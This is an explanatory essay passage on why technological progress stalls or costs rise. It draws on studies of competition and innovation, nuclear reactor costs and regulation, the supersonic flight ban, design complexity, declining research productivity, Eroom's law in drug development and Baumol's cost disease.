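The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition can discourage innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, explain that firms recover the cost of research only if they can temporarily charge more than the cost of production. If rivals copy an invention immediately, the price falls to the cost of production and the inventor can't recover the research spending. A monopolist can also pay for research from its profits when outside investors won't. The inventor in Arrow's comparison earns 500 only because producers must pay the royalty, and Arrow ignores the difficulty of making them pay.

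*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found evidence for both views in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, giving often-cited ones more weight, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patenting followed an inverted U, rising with competition until margins fell to about 5%, then declining as competition increased further.

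In their explanation, firms with equally good technology innovate to escape competition, because rivalry has already reduced what they earn without innovating. Firms that have fallen behind have little profit to lose, and competition reduces what they would gain by catching up. As competition increases, more industries consist of a leader and a laggard, so competition eventually discourages more innovation than it encourages. Innovation can also affect competition, so Aghion and colleagues checked their result using privatizations, European trade reforms and monopoly investigations, which changed competition in different industries at different times, and found much the same curve.

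Later tests gave conflicting results. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, while Correa et al. found faster progress in more competitive American industries. A Japanese replication, also titled *Competition and Innovation*, found the inverted U, but the result was fragile when the model let the slope vary between industries or decades. The statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*. He found a probability of over 99% that the curve rose and then fell, but only because the model made every industry follow a curve of the same shape. Griffith, who worked on the original study, and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, but that the effect of competition is more often positive than negative.

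These studies can't settle whether monopoly causes stalls. Nearly all the British industries had average margins below 15%, so the data provide little evidence about protected monopolies. Patents also don't show whether the best product on the market improved.

### When a new method interrupts production

Arrow's monopolist gains less from innovating partly because it sells fewer units. But firms that face new competition often become more productive even when their output doesn't change. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2008) suggests this is because new methods often disrupt production at first, and a monopolist loses more profit on each missed sale. When Japanese steelmakers adopted a new kind of furnace in the 1950s and 1960s, their productivity fell by 14% and took three years to recover.

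Suppose a factory sells 100 units a year, and a new method would cut costs by 10 per unit but stop production for six months. Over two years, the factory would lose 50 sales and save 10 on each of the other 150 units, or 1,500 in total. If competition holds its profit margin to 5 per unit, the lost sales cost it 250 and the switch is worthwhile. If the factory is a monopolist with a margin of 40, they cost 2,000 and it is better off keeping the old method.

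Over five years, though, the savings would reach 4,500 and even the monopolist would gain. The model therefore best explains a monopolist's reluctance when the interruption is long or managers care mainly about the near future. A firm also loses fewer sales if its customers will wait or if it can build up stocks beforehand.

### Iron ore before and after Brazil

For nearly a century, only mines near the Great Lakes supplied iron ore to the steelworks around Chicago and Cleveland, because shipping ore from elsewhere cost too much. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore would have cost over 20% more than local ore in Chicago. Steel production then collapsed in Europe and America, ore prices fell, and by the early 1980s Brazilian ore was over 20% cheaper.

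Output per hour in the American mines hardly changed during the 1970s, then doubled between 1980 and 1987. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) finds that conventional explanations account for little of this increase. There was no major new technology, and investment was at record lows. In Minnesota, closing the less productive mines accounted for at most 7% of the gain.

Most of the improvement came from new work rules. Under the old ones, machine operators couldn't make simple repairs, and repair workers were split into nearly 30 categories and could do only the jobs in their own. Machines stood idle until the right person arrived. After the rules changed, repair staff at Minnesota's largest mine fell from about half of the workforce to a quarter. Holmes and colleagues think the companies hadn't changed the rules earlier because doing so might have led to a long strike, which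 would have cost them more while ore was expensive. Schmitz suggests that managers and workers may also have disagreed about how to divide the gains.

The ore industries of Brazil and Australia, which faced much less pressure, became only slightly more productive in the 1980s, so a worldwide advance in mining probably doesn't explain the American gains. But new owners of one Australian mine, Robe River, imposed similar changes in 1986 without any crisis, and output per hour tripled. A determined owner, like competition, can force a company to use methods it has neglected.

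### Two inventive monopolies

Bell Labs looks like strong evidence for Schumpeter. It was the research arm of AT&T, which dominated the American telephone system, and its scientists invented the transistor and the solar cell. AT&T's local companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which had over 90% of the market.

In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case with a consent decree. It had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free and stay out of other industries, but it kept Western Electric. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's. It compared AT&T's patents with others of the same age and field that had previously been cited as often.

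The decree increased citations of Bell's patents by 17% over five years, and small or young companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. None of the increase came in telecommunications, where Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so newcomers could use Bell's technology but couldn't reach its customers.

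Bell Labs shows that a monopoly can make great inventions, but Bell was an unusual monopoly because regulators let it earn a set return on its investment, which made research less risky. A federal investigation in 1934 also found that Bell used only 4,225 of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled. Many other firms helped turn the transistor into the modern chip, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the antitrust case with helping the independent chip industry get started.

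ASML is a harder case for Arrow's theory, because it has kept improving its extreme-ultraviolet machines although nobody else sells them. It has reasons to do so that Arrow's monopolist lacks. A chipmaker with enough machines will buy another only if it is better, so ASML competes with its own past products. Its main customers are also large and closely involved. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and promised about €1.4 billion for its research. (The dominant suppliers of AI chips also depend on a few rich customers who want better products.)

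Arrow's result is also about cheaper ways of making an existing product, whereas ASML mainly sells better products. In the model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, if a new product is better than the old one, a monopolist gains more from adding it than a newcomer would. The lack of a rival may affect ASML's prices more than its progress, though machines that cost $380 million are also extremely hard to build.

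### Rockets for a government customer

When a market has a single buyer, the way that customer buys can weaken competition even if several firms could do the work. Governments often buy rockets and weapons on cost-plus contracts, which repay the supplier's costs and add a fee. A supplier that finds a way to save $20 million keeps the money under a fixed-price contract, but under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee it keeps none of it, and its lower costs may reduce what it can charge next time.

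Arrow describes such a contract as a form of insurance. Companies may refuse to develop something very uncertain at a fixed price, so the government takes the risk, but this also weakens the incentive to be efficient. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch adds that before the Second World War, companies built prototype aircraft with their own money, and the American military flew them before choosing a winner. Later, he says, the military chose from drawings, which favoured optimistic promises, and the winner then faced no more competition.

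From 1970 to 2000, launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $18,500 on average, according to the NASA engineer Harry Jones. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their rocket businesses, which left the American military with one company to launch its largest satellites. That year NASA also began offering companies fixed payments for reaching milestones as they developed rockets and spacecraft to supply the space station. The companies had to contribute their own money and cover any overruns.

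One of them, SpaceX, developed the Falcon 9 rocket for about $300 million. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that its traditional approach would have cost nearly $4 billion. By 2013 SpaceX was advertising launches of up to 13 tonnes for $56.5 million, or about $4,300 a kilogram. List prices for a full load aren't strictly comparable with Jones's average, but the price fell too far for that difference to explain it. The Falcon 9 burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, as rockets had in the 1950s, and SpaceX had not yet reused one.

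SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and flew a used one in 2017. Reuse cut the company's costs, but its list price for a launch rose from $62 million in 2016 to about $70 million in 2024, which is only a modest fall after inflation. By then SpaceX had few serious rivals. Arrow's monopolist likewise passes on only part of a saving, cutting its price by 5 when its cost falls by 10.

Fixed prices don't guarantee success. Boeing lost about $2 billion on its fixed-price contract for the Starliner crew capsule, and such losses make companies reluctant to bid. NASA could still send astronauts to the space station because it had also hired SpaceX.

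### The one-aircraft air force

In the early 1980s Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, observed that the cost of a fighter aircraft quadrupled every ten years. At that rate, he said, the entire American defence budget would buy one aircraft in 2054. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, later estimated that the costs of various types of military aircraft had risen by 7–12% a year, before adjusting for inflation. At 8% a year, costs quadruple in 18 years.

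Small orders make this worse. The US Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers and bought 21. Development cost roughly $25 billion, or about $1.2 billion per aircraft. Spread over 132 aircraft, it would have been about $190 million each. A high price leads the government to order fewer aircraft, which raises the price of each one again.

The government also sets the performance requirements. An airline can choose a slower aircraft because it is cheaper, but a company that offers an air force 90% of the required performance at half the price may not qualify. A newer fighter also does more than the one it replaces, so a higher price alone does not mean progress has stalled. Growing complexity accounts for part of the increase. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Augustine's trend comes from weak competition.

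The military has sometimes brought in a second supplier. In 1984 the US Air Force began dividing its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney, previously the only supplier. The Air Force got better warranties and more durable engines, but the aircraft kept getting more expensive.

### Telling a missing rival from a physical limit

The best evidence that a lack of competition caused a stall is progress resuming after a new competitor arrives, while the physics stays the same. The iron mines meet this test well, because they kept the same ore and much of the same equipment, and similar industries that faced less pressure improved little. Rockets meet it less clearly, because new competition, a new kind of contract and an unusually ambitious company all arrived together. American telephone equipment after 1956 doesn't provide a test, because the decree never gave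 newcomers access to Bell's customers.

A stall that continues despite strong competition needs another explanation. Intel and AMD were competing fiercely when processor clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, and neither found an affordable way to handle the heat that higher speeds produced.

This test works only after a competitor has arrived. Before then, a forecaster can look for better methods that already work elsewhere but that the dominant firm has not adopted. For example, mining companies could have let machine operators make simple repairs at any time in the 1970s. Competition would not have removed a physical limit such as the thermal voltage of a transistor at room temperature.

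## When do regulation and safety requirements reverse a trend?

A new competitor can't restart progress if the law forbids the better product or makes it far more expensive to build. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, so airlines couldn't sell supersonic trips from New York to Los Angeles. Nuclear reactors stayed legal, but American utilities paid nearly three times as much for reactors finished after 1979 as for those finished in the previous eight years. Regulation contributed to that increase, but researchers still disagree about how much.

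### How rules raise costs

Short of banning a product, a regulator can require extra equipment and checks. The EPR, a recent European reactor, has two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* estimates that it needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. (Breakthrough is a think tank that supports nuclear power.)

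Regulators can also order changes during construction. These cost much more than the same changes made at the design stage, because workers may have to tear out finished work while other crews wait for new drawings. ExchangeMonitor's *Growing cost of U.S. nuclear construction is triggered by policy decisions* (2026) reports that the political scientist Roger Pielke considers such changes the largest cause of rising American reactor costs.

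Finally, delay is expensive when a project has already absorbed a lot of borrowed money. If a builder spends an amount *C* at a steady rate over *T* years and pays interest at a rate *r*, the bill on completion is

$$C \times \frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 7% interest, a plant that costs $5 billion before interest costs $6.2 billion if construction takes six years and $7.8 billion if it takes twelve. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke estimates that each extra year of licensing adds $700 million to a $10 billion project at the same rate. That would be right for a finished plant that isn't allowed to open. A year's delay before construction starts adds much less interest, because the owner has spent only a small part of the $10 billion.

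Rules can also help a technology improve. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how a central authority in China keeps the rules stable and coordinates standard designs, while the state provides steady electricity prices and cheap loans. Construction costs per watt had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, even though China adopted more advanced safety features after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Liu and colleagues attribute this mostly to Chinese-made parts, some of which cost half as much as imports. Stable rules may have helped mainly by making it worthwhile to build factories for those parts.

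### Did costs jump when the rules changed?

Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, but American reactors became more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that costs rose by about 115% each time total capacity doubled. New designs weren't the only reason, because for three of the four standard designs that utilities built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

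These are overnight costs, which exclude interest paid during construction. Including interest makes the increase steeper, because it accounted for about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later.

In Breakthrough's essay, Ted Nordhaus argues that reactor costs rose in two steps, each after a major rule change. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that nuclear licensing had to comply with a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years while regulators rewrote their standards, and reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on plants already under construction. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median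 cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

The timing supports Nordhaus, but the factor of 2.8 probably overstates the effect of the new rules. Projects that were slow and expensive for other reasons were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so they are overrepresented in the later group. At least one plant did not fit the pattern. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

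Nuclear power had problems before the accident at Three Mile Island. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs stopped falling and began to rise in the late 1960s and 1970s. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, report that utilities made 40% of their eventual reactor cancellations before the accident. They agree that the accident raised costs, partly through new rules, but think that unpredictable electricity demand and competition from other sources were already undermining the industry.

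Koomey and colleagues also object to the data Nordhaus relies on, which he compiled with Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip. They say that overnight costs leave out much of the real expense of slow construction. This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't weaken the case against regulation. If new rules delayed a plant, its overnight cost excludes the extra interest and so understates how much the rules added to the plant's cost.

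Some of the extra money bought safety, so a reactor from 1987 is not quite the same product as one from 1970. A chart of construction costs doesn't show the value of that added safety. Nordhaus thinks the gain was small, since even the accident at Three Mile Island gave people within 50 miles an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray.

### Taking the bill apart

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 cost items for a single Westinghouse reactor design in 1976 and 1987 to find out which ones accounted for the increase in total cost. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. The rest came from direct costs, which are the materials, equipment and labour that go into the physical plant.

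Much of this office work may have been a response to regulation, so the 72% is not necessarily evidence of bad management. In 1988 the compilers of the cost data listed multiplying safety rules, constant redesign to meet them, and managers preoccupied with inspections among the likely reasons. They also listed low morale, which they attributed to all the other factors.

To separate these causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one part of the plant in detail. The containment building is a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. For each material in it, they used roughly this formula:

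$$\text{cost} = \text{volume} \times \left(\text{material price} + \frac{\text{hourly wage}}{\text{volume installed per hour}}\right)$$

When several factors change a cost at once, logarithms can divide the change between them. Suppose a wall needs 1.5 times as much concrete and workers install it half as fast, so the labour cost triples. The larger volume accounts for ln(1.5)/ln(3), or 37%, of the increase, and the slower work accounts for the other 63%.

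From 1976 to 1987 the building's design stayed the same, and its cost rose mainly because workers installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. Productivity was falling throughout American construction, but it fell five to six times faster at nuclear sites, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island. According to one set of interviews, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews got in each other's way.

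Between 1987 and 2017, the main cause was a new Westinghouse design that relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling. The design separates the steel shell from the concrete around it, so each must support itself, and the steel is five times as thick.

Over the whole period, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost to safety staff and procedures that interfered with work on site, another 30% to research and redesign, and the remaining 40% or so to work that got worse for other reasons, including morale. But the redesign was partly meant to improve safety, and morale may have suffered partly because rule changes forced people to redo their work, so 30% is closer to a lower bound on regulation's share. This estimate can't be applied to whole plants, because the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976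 and 1987.

Differences between plants under the same regulator suggest that good management mattered a great deal. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two official cost models of the same type of reactor, both for plants entering service in 1987. In the models, a plant built with typical American construction experience cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months, while one built with better experience cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. Regulation may still account for some of the gap, because rule changes are most disruptive when a plant is half built.

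Forsyth and colleagues attribute 36% of the cost of redone work to the regulator. They assumed skill ratings for the engineers and builders and attributed the remaining cost to the regulator, so different ratings would change the figure.

### Reactors in France and South Korea

France is the most useful comparison because its rules were stable and one state-owned utility, EDF, bought reactors in large batches. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) estimates the cost of each reactor series in thousands of 1998 francs per kilowatt.

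| Series | Built | Reactors | Average construction time (months) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 1971–1979 | 6 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 1974–1985 | 18 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 1976–1987 | 10 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 1977–1986 | 8 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P'4 | 1979–1993 | 12 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 1984–1999 | 4 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

Grubler estimates that costs per kilowatt rose by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from the first French reactors to the last. He thinks safety features had little to do with it. EDF wanted larger reactors and French manufacturers wanted more French parts, so they gradually abandoned a proven American design. EDF also slowed construction after 1981, when it had more capacity than it needed.

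The size of the increase is uncertain. After the French Court of Auditors published construction costs in 2012, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that the later reactors had cost much less than Grubler estimated. In a shorter account of the same work, they estimated that costs rose by a factor of about 1.5 overall. Koomey and colleagues, including Grubler, reply that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

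Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell as EDF repeated the same type of reactor, and that reactors with better safety records cost more. EDF had added safety features to new reactors even when the rules changed little, so safety costs could rise under stable regulation. The sample is small, though, because the auditors reported costs only for pairs of reactors.

France's first EPR, Flamanville 3, took 17 years to connect to the grid. *Lessons From France’s Nuclear Program* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, reports a cost of €13.2 billion according to EDF and €23.7 billion according to the auditors. ITIF blames an overambitious design, poor organisation and the loss of skilled workers.

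South Korea is the only one of the seven countries in Breakthrough's data where reactor costs fell continuously. It began by importing large foreign reactors, and a single company designs, builds and operates its plants. Koomey and colleagues warn that the South Korean figures come from that company and that nobody has independently audited them.

Pielke argues that the American cost increase must have been a policy choice, because some countries avoided rising costs. He may be right, but those policies include who owns the utilities and who manages construction, as well as safety rules. Liu and colleagues estimate that American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If costs would have risen by a factor of 1.5 to 3 anyway, as they did in France, conditions specific to the United States would account for the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 7. This estimate is rough, because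 France started with an American design that already reflected some of the earlier American safety rules.

The United States may soon provide a better test of whether licensing procedures make nuclear reactors expensive. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) reports that the government has ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make sweeping changes to its licensing rules. If reactors stay just as expensive under faster and more predictable licensing, the NRC's procedures will be harder to blame.

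### The ban on supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973 after surveys found that people were worried about the noise (Maharishi, 2026, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*).

The US government began to reverse its ban on supersonic flight with an executive order in 2025. On June 30, 2026, the FAA proposed interim noise standards to replace the ban, and the order calls for final standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*). In July, officials were still working to speed up approvals (The News International, 2026, *US moves to fast-track air taxis, supersonic aircrafts to advance 'next-generation aviation'*). The ban therefore probably still applied at the end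 of 2026.

The ban on supersonic flight over land can't explain why supersonic airliners failed on ocean routes, where it never applied. Maharishi mentions three-hour flights from New York to London as a possible benefit of the new rule, but Concorde already flew that route, and too few passengers would pay its fares to support a successor. Pan Am and TWA also gave up their options on Concorde before the ban took effect, though they may have expected it.

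The ban did close the large market for flights within the United States, which could have raised prices everywhere. Larger sales would have spread the development cost over more aircraft, the reverse of what happened with the B-2 bomber, but wouldn't have reduced fuel consumption.

The ban may have done more harm to research on quieter aircraft. Because it limited speed rather than noise, a manufacturer that eliminated the boom would still have gained no new routes over American land. The FAA's proposal would change that incentive. NASA is already testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

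If the FAA lifts its ban on supersonic flight over land and airlines still don't order quiet supersonic aircraft, high running costs will look like the main obstacle. Large orders for domestic routes would suggest that the ban had held the technology back, though half a century of improvements in engines and materials would also be part of the explanation.

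## Why do some technologies cost more as they advance?

New rules made American nuclear reactors more expensive, but costs can rise even when the rules stay the same. A drug company spends far more on research for each new medicine than it did in 1950, mainly because worthwhile improvements have become harder to achieve. A string quartet also costs more to hire than it did in 1950, though nobody has tried to improve it. Musicians' pay has risen with wages in the rest of the economy, while the music still takes just as long to play.

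As a technology advances, its growing complexity often makes each further gain take more research. Cost disease also raises the price of the labour used to make the product.

### Parts that depend on other parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a design as a network of components. Changing one component forces changes in others, in the way that a thinner laptop needs a different battery, keyboard and cooling system. Their model represents innovation as trial and error:

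1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find every component that a change to it affects, including itself. Call the number of these *d*.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before. Otherwise, keep the old ones.

Suppose a component can cost anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that each one now costs 0.1. If a component has no links to others, one attempt in ten will make it cheaper. If a change also affects a second component, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens one time in 50. If it affects five components, their new costs must total less than 0.5, which happens about one time in 3,800.

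Success also becomes rarer as costs fall, because a random draw is less likely to beat a cheap component than an expensive one. In the long run this gives

$$\text{cost} \propto (\text{number of attempts})^{-1/(\gamma d^*)}$$

Here *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component, and *d*\* is the complexity of the design. If every component affects the same number of others, *d*\* equals *d*. The table shows the effect of complexity when *γ* is 1.

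| Components affected by each change (*d*) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the component alone) | 50% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 8-fold |
| 5 | 13% | 32-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024-fold |

The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run exponent, so a machine with thousands of parts can eventually improve as fast as one with ten, although it takes longer to reach that rate. Designers can therefore speed up progress by reducing the links between parts, for example by agreeing on standard connections.

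In most real designs, some components have more links than others. A component can become cheaper through a change that starts with it or with any other component that affects it. The easiest change is the one that involves the fewest components, and *d*\* is that number for the component that is hardest to improve. As the other components get cheaper, that component comes to dominate the total cost.

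If a design has only one such bottleneck, its cost falls in rare, large steps with long flat periods between them. These flat periods look like stalls but are part of normal improvement. If several components are equally hard to improve, their steps average out and progress looks smoother.

Costs never rise in this model, because it rejects every change that would raise them. Complexity alone therefore slows the fall in costs but cannot reverse it. A reversal requires something else, such as customers demanding more performance and designers adding parts to supply it, as has happened with each new generation of military aircraft.

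The model also leaves out much of what engineers do. They learn from earlier attempts and can redesign the network, while the model assumes random guesses and fixed links. McNerney and colleagues propose testing the model by mapping the links in many technologies and comparing them with past rates of improvement, but nobody has an independent way to measure *γ*. More than a decade later, Singh and colleagues still described the effect of complexity as a conjecture. Using patent citations, they estimated improvement rates for 1,757 fields, ranging from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 229% for one kind of network software. Most of the fastest fields were in software. Programmers can often change one part of a program without touching the rest, which fits the model, but they can also test and copy their work almost for free, which could also explain the fast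 improvement.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Whatever makes improvements harder to find, the effect should appear in research productivity, the rate of improvement obtained per unit of research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured it using a simple identity:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{research effort}$$

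"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) calculates research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since the rate of improvement stayed about the same, research productivity fell by the same factor, or nearly 7% a year.

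American crops show a similar pattern. Yields rose fairly steadily between 1969 and 2009, but the effort spent on improving seeds grew about sixfold for wheat and more than twentyfold for maize and soybeans. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues divided the years of life saved from cancer by the number of published clinical trials. This ratio fell from more than eight years per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s to just over one in 2006. The decline wasn't continuous, because cancer research had become more productive in the decade before the mid-1980s. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years. Clancy reviews these results and other evidence in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

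Progress can continue even as research productivity falls. Companies kept transistor counts rising steadily for more than 40 years by hiring more researchers, while research productivity fell sharply. A forecaster in 1985 who looked only at the falling productivity might have predicted a stall decades too early.

The transistor density of chips grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so each 1% gain in density made further research about 0.2% less productive. If that relation held and companies had frozen their research effort instead of hiring more researchers, growth in density would have halved to roughly 17% a year after about 15 years. The slowdown would have been gradual, partly because research gets harder less quickly when progress slows.

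Research effort that can't keep growing is therefore a better warning sign than falling research productivity. Effort that grows nearly 7% a year doubles about every ten years, much faster than the workforce grows in any rich country. An industry can sustain this for decades by drawing people and money from elsewhere, and perhaps for longer if AI systems do some of the research, but eventually it becomes too large a share of the economy to keep growing at that rate.

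One objection to how Bloom and colleagues read their data, raised in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, is that progress need not be measured in percentages. In 1971, doubling the transistors on Intel's first microprocessor meant adding 2,300. By 2014, doubling the number on an ordinary processor meant adding over a billion, and each researcher was adding more than 20,000 times as many as in 1971. Percentages still seem better for judging stalls, because Moore's law is a percentage trend and the industry planned around it. But when a technology improves by a fixed amount each year, as many crop yields do, measuring in percentages causes some of the measured fall in research productivity.

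The other objection is that Moore's law doesn't seem to depend on effort. Singh and colleagues base this on earlier work by Magee, one of the team, which found that the law held even when the number of patents was not growing exponentially. But patents are an output of research as well as a rough measure of it, and the amount a company spends on each one can rise greatly. The growth in spending on chip research is hard to dismiss, though we can't tell from it how fast chips would have improved if spending hadn't grown.

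### Drugs per billion dollars

Drug research has had a much worse record than chips. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a hundredfold fall. Jack Scannell, a drug-industry analyst, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. Approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year while spending climbed, so the record looks like a plateau when charted as new drugs and a severe reversal when charted as new drugs per dollar.

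Scannell and colleagues gave four explanations, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarizes:

- They called the first "better than the Beatles". A new pop song would struggle to sell if the whole Beatles catalogue were nearly free, and a new drug has to beat every good old drug whose patent has expired.
- Regulators have become more cautious. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress tightened the rules for approval. Later scandals added requirements, and regulators rarely removed any.
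- Companies tended to "throw money at it". Profits were high for decades, so managers responded to problems by adding staff and budget.
- Researchers overestimated "brute force", meaning the value of molecular biology and of machines that test huge numbers of compounds.

Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* now treats old drugs as arguably the most important cause of the decline. After a drug's patent expires, its price often drops by about 90%, and it works as well as before. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. They leave little profit in diseases that researchers have already learned to treat, such as high blood pressure, so companies move to harder ones, such as Alzheimer's disease.

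An old antidepressant competes with its successors indefinitely, whereas an old processor soon becomes useless for new software, which helps its maker sell the next one. Research productivity can therefore fall even if ideas are no harder to find. Complexity is only part of the reason new drugs cost more to develop. Competition from cheap older drugs is closer to the problem of buyers who already have enough, and regulation also adds to the cost.

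The weakness of brute force is more like a bottleneck in McNerney's model. DNA sequencing and other research tools became cheaper by orders of magnitude, but about 90% of drugs that reach human trials still fail. The animals and cell cultures that companies use to choose drugs are often poor guides to what will happen in patients. According to the interview by Lubroth, raising the correlation between a test's results and patients' results by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds. The best tests also fall out of use, because the good drugs they find become cheap generics and companies are left with diseases for which the tests are bad.

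The long decline stopped around 2010. Scannell describes a modest improvement since then, and in the later interview calls the series flat. Approvals have roughly doubled, and BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts 56 for 2025. If drugs per dollar stayed flat, spending must have roughly doubled too. Many of the newer drugs treat rare genetic diseases, for which laboratory tests are more reliable, but each drug has fewer eligible patients.

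Other measures look less encouraging. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* follows the largest drug companies and finds that the cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, an increase of about half after inflation. The companies' expected return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers 200 companies and more than 80,000 trials, also finds that efficiency has stabilized, but it does not call this a lasting recovery because too many drugs still fail in late trials.

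Some of the hundredfold fall reflects higher pay for scientists rather than harder discovery. Scannell's measure adjusts spending for general inflation, but scientists' pay has risen faster than prices, so a laboratory that worked exactly as it did in 1950 would cost much more to run today, even after that adjustment. Bloom and colleagues, who adjust for skilled wages, find that drug research productivity fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. The two estimates cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable.

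### Why the string quartet keeps getting more expensive

The economist William Baumol explained this kind of increase in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). The argument starts from the labour cost of a product:

$$\text{labour cost per unit} = \frac{\text{hourly wage}}{\text{output per hour}}$$

Suppose factories double both their output per hour and their wages. The labour cost of a factory product stays the same. A string quartet still needs four musicians for the same number of minutes, so its output per hour hasn't changed. But if musicians' pay stayed where it was, many would leave for better-paid work. The quartet's pay must therefore rise with other wages. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* describes this raise as the price of keeping the cellist from changing careers. As a result, the labour cost of a concert doubles.

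The musicians are no less efficient than before, and society can still afford the concert. The average worker's pay has also doubled, so a ticket takes the same number of hours of work to buy. People whose pay has lagged behind are worse off, a problem that *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* examines for personal services.

In *Baumol's Diseases*, William Nordhaus tested the theory on American industries from 1948 to 2001. In industries with slow productivity growth, prices clearly rose faster, and output grew more slowly. These industries also took up a growing share of the economy, which lowered overall productivity growth. Baumol's account of prices therefore has good support, at least across broad industries.

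### When the cheap part stops mattering

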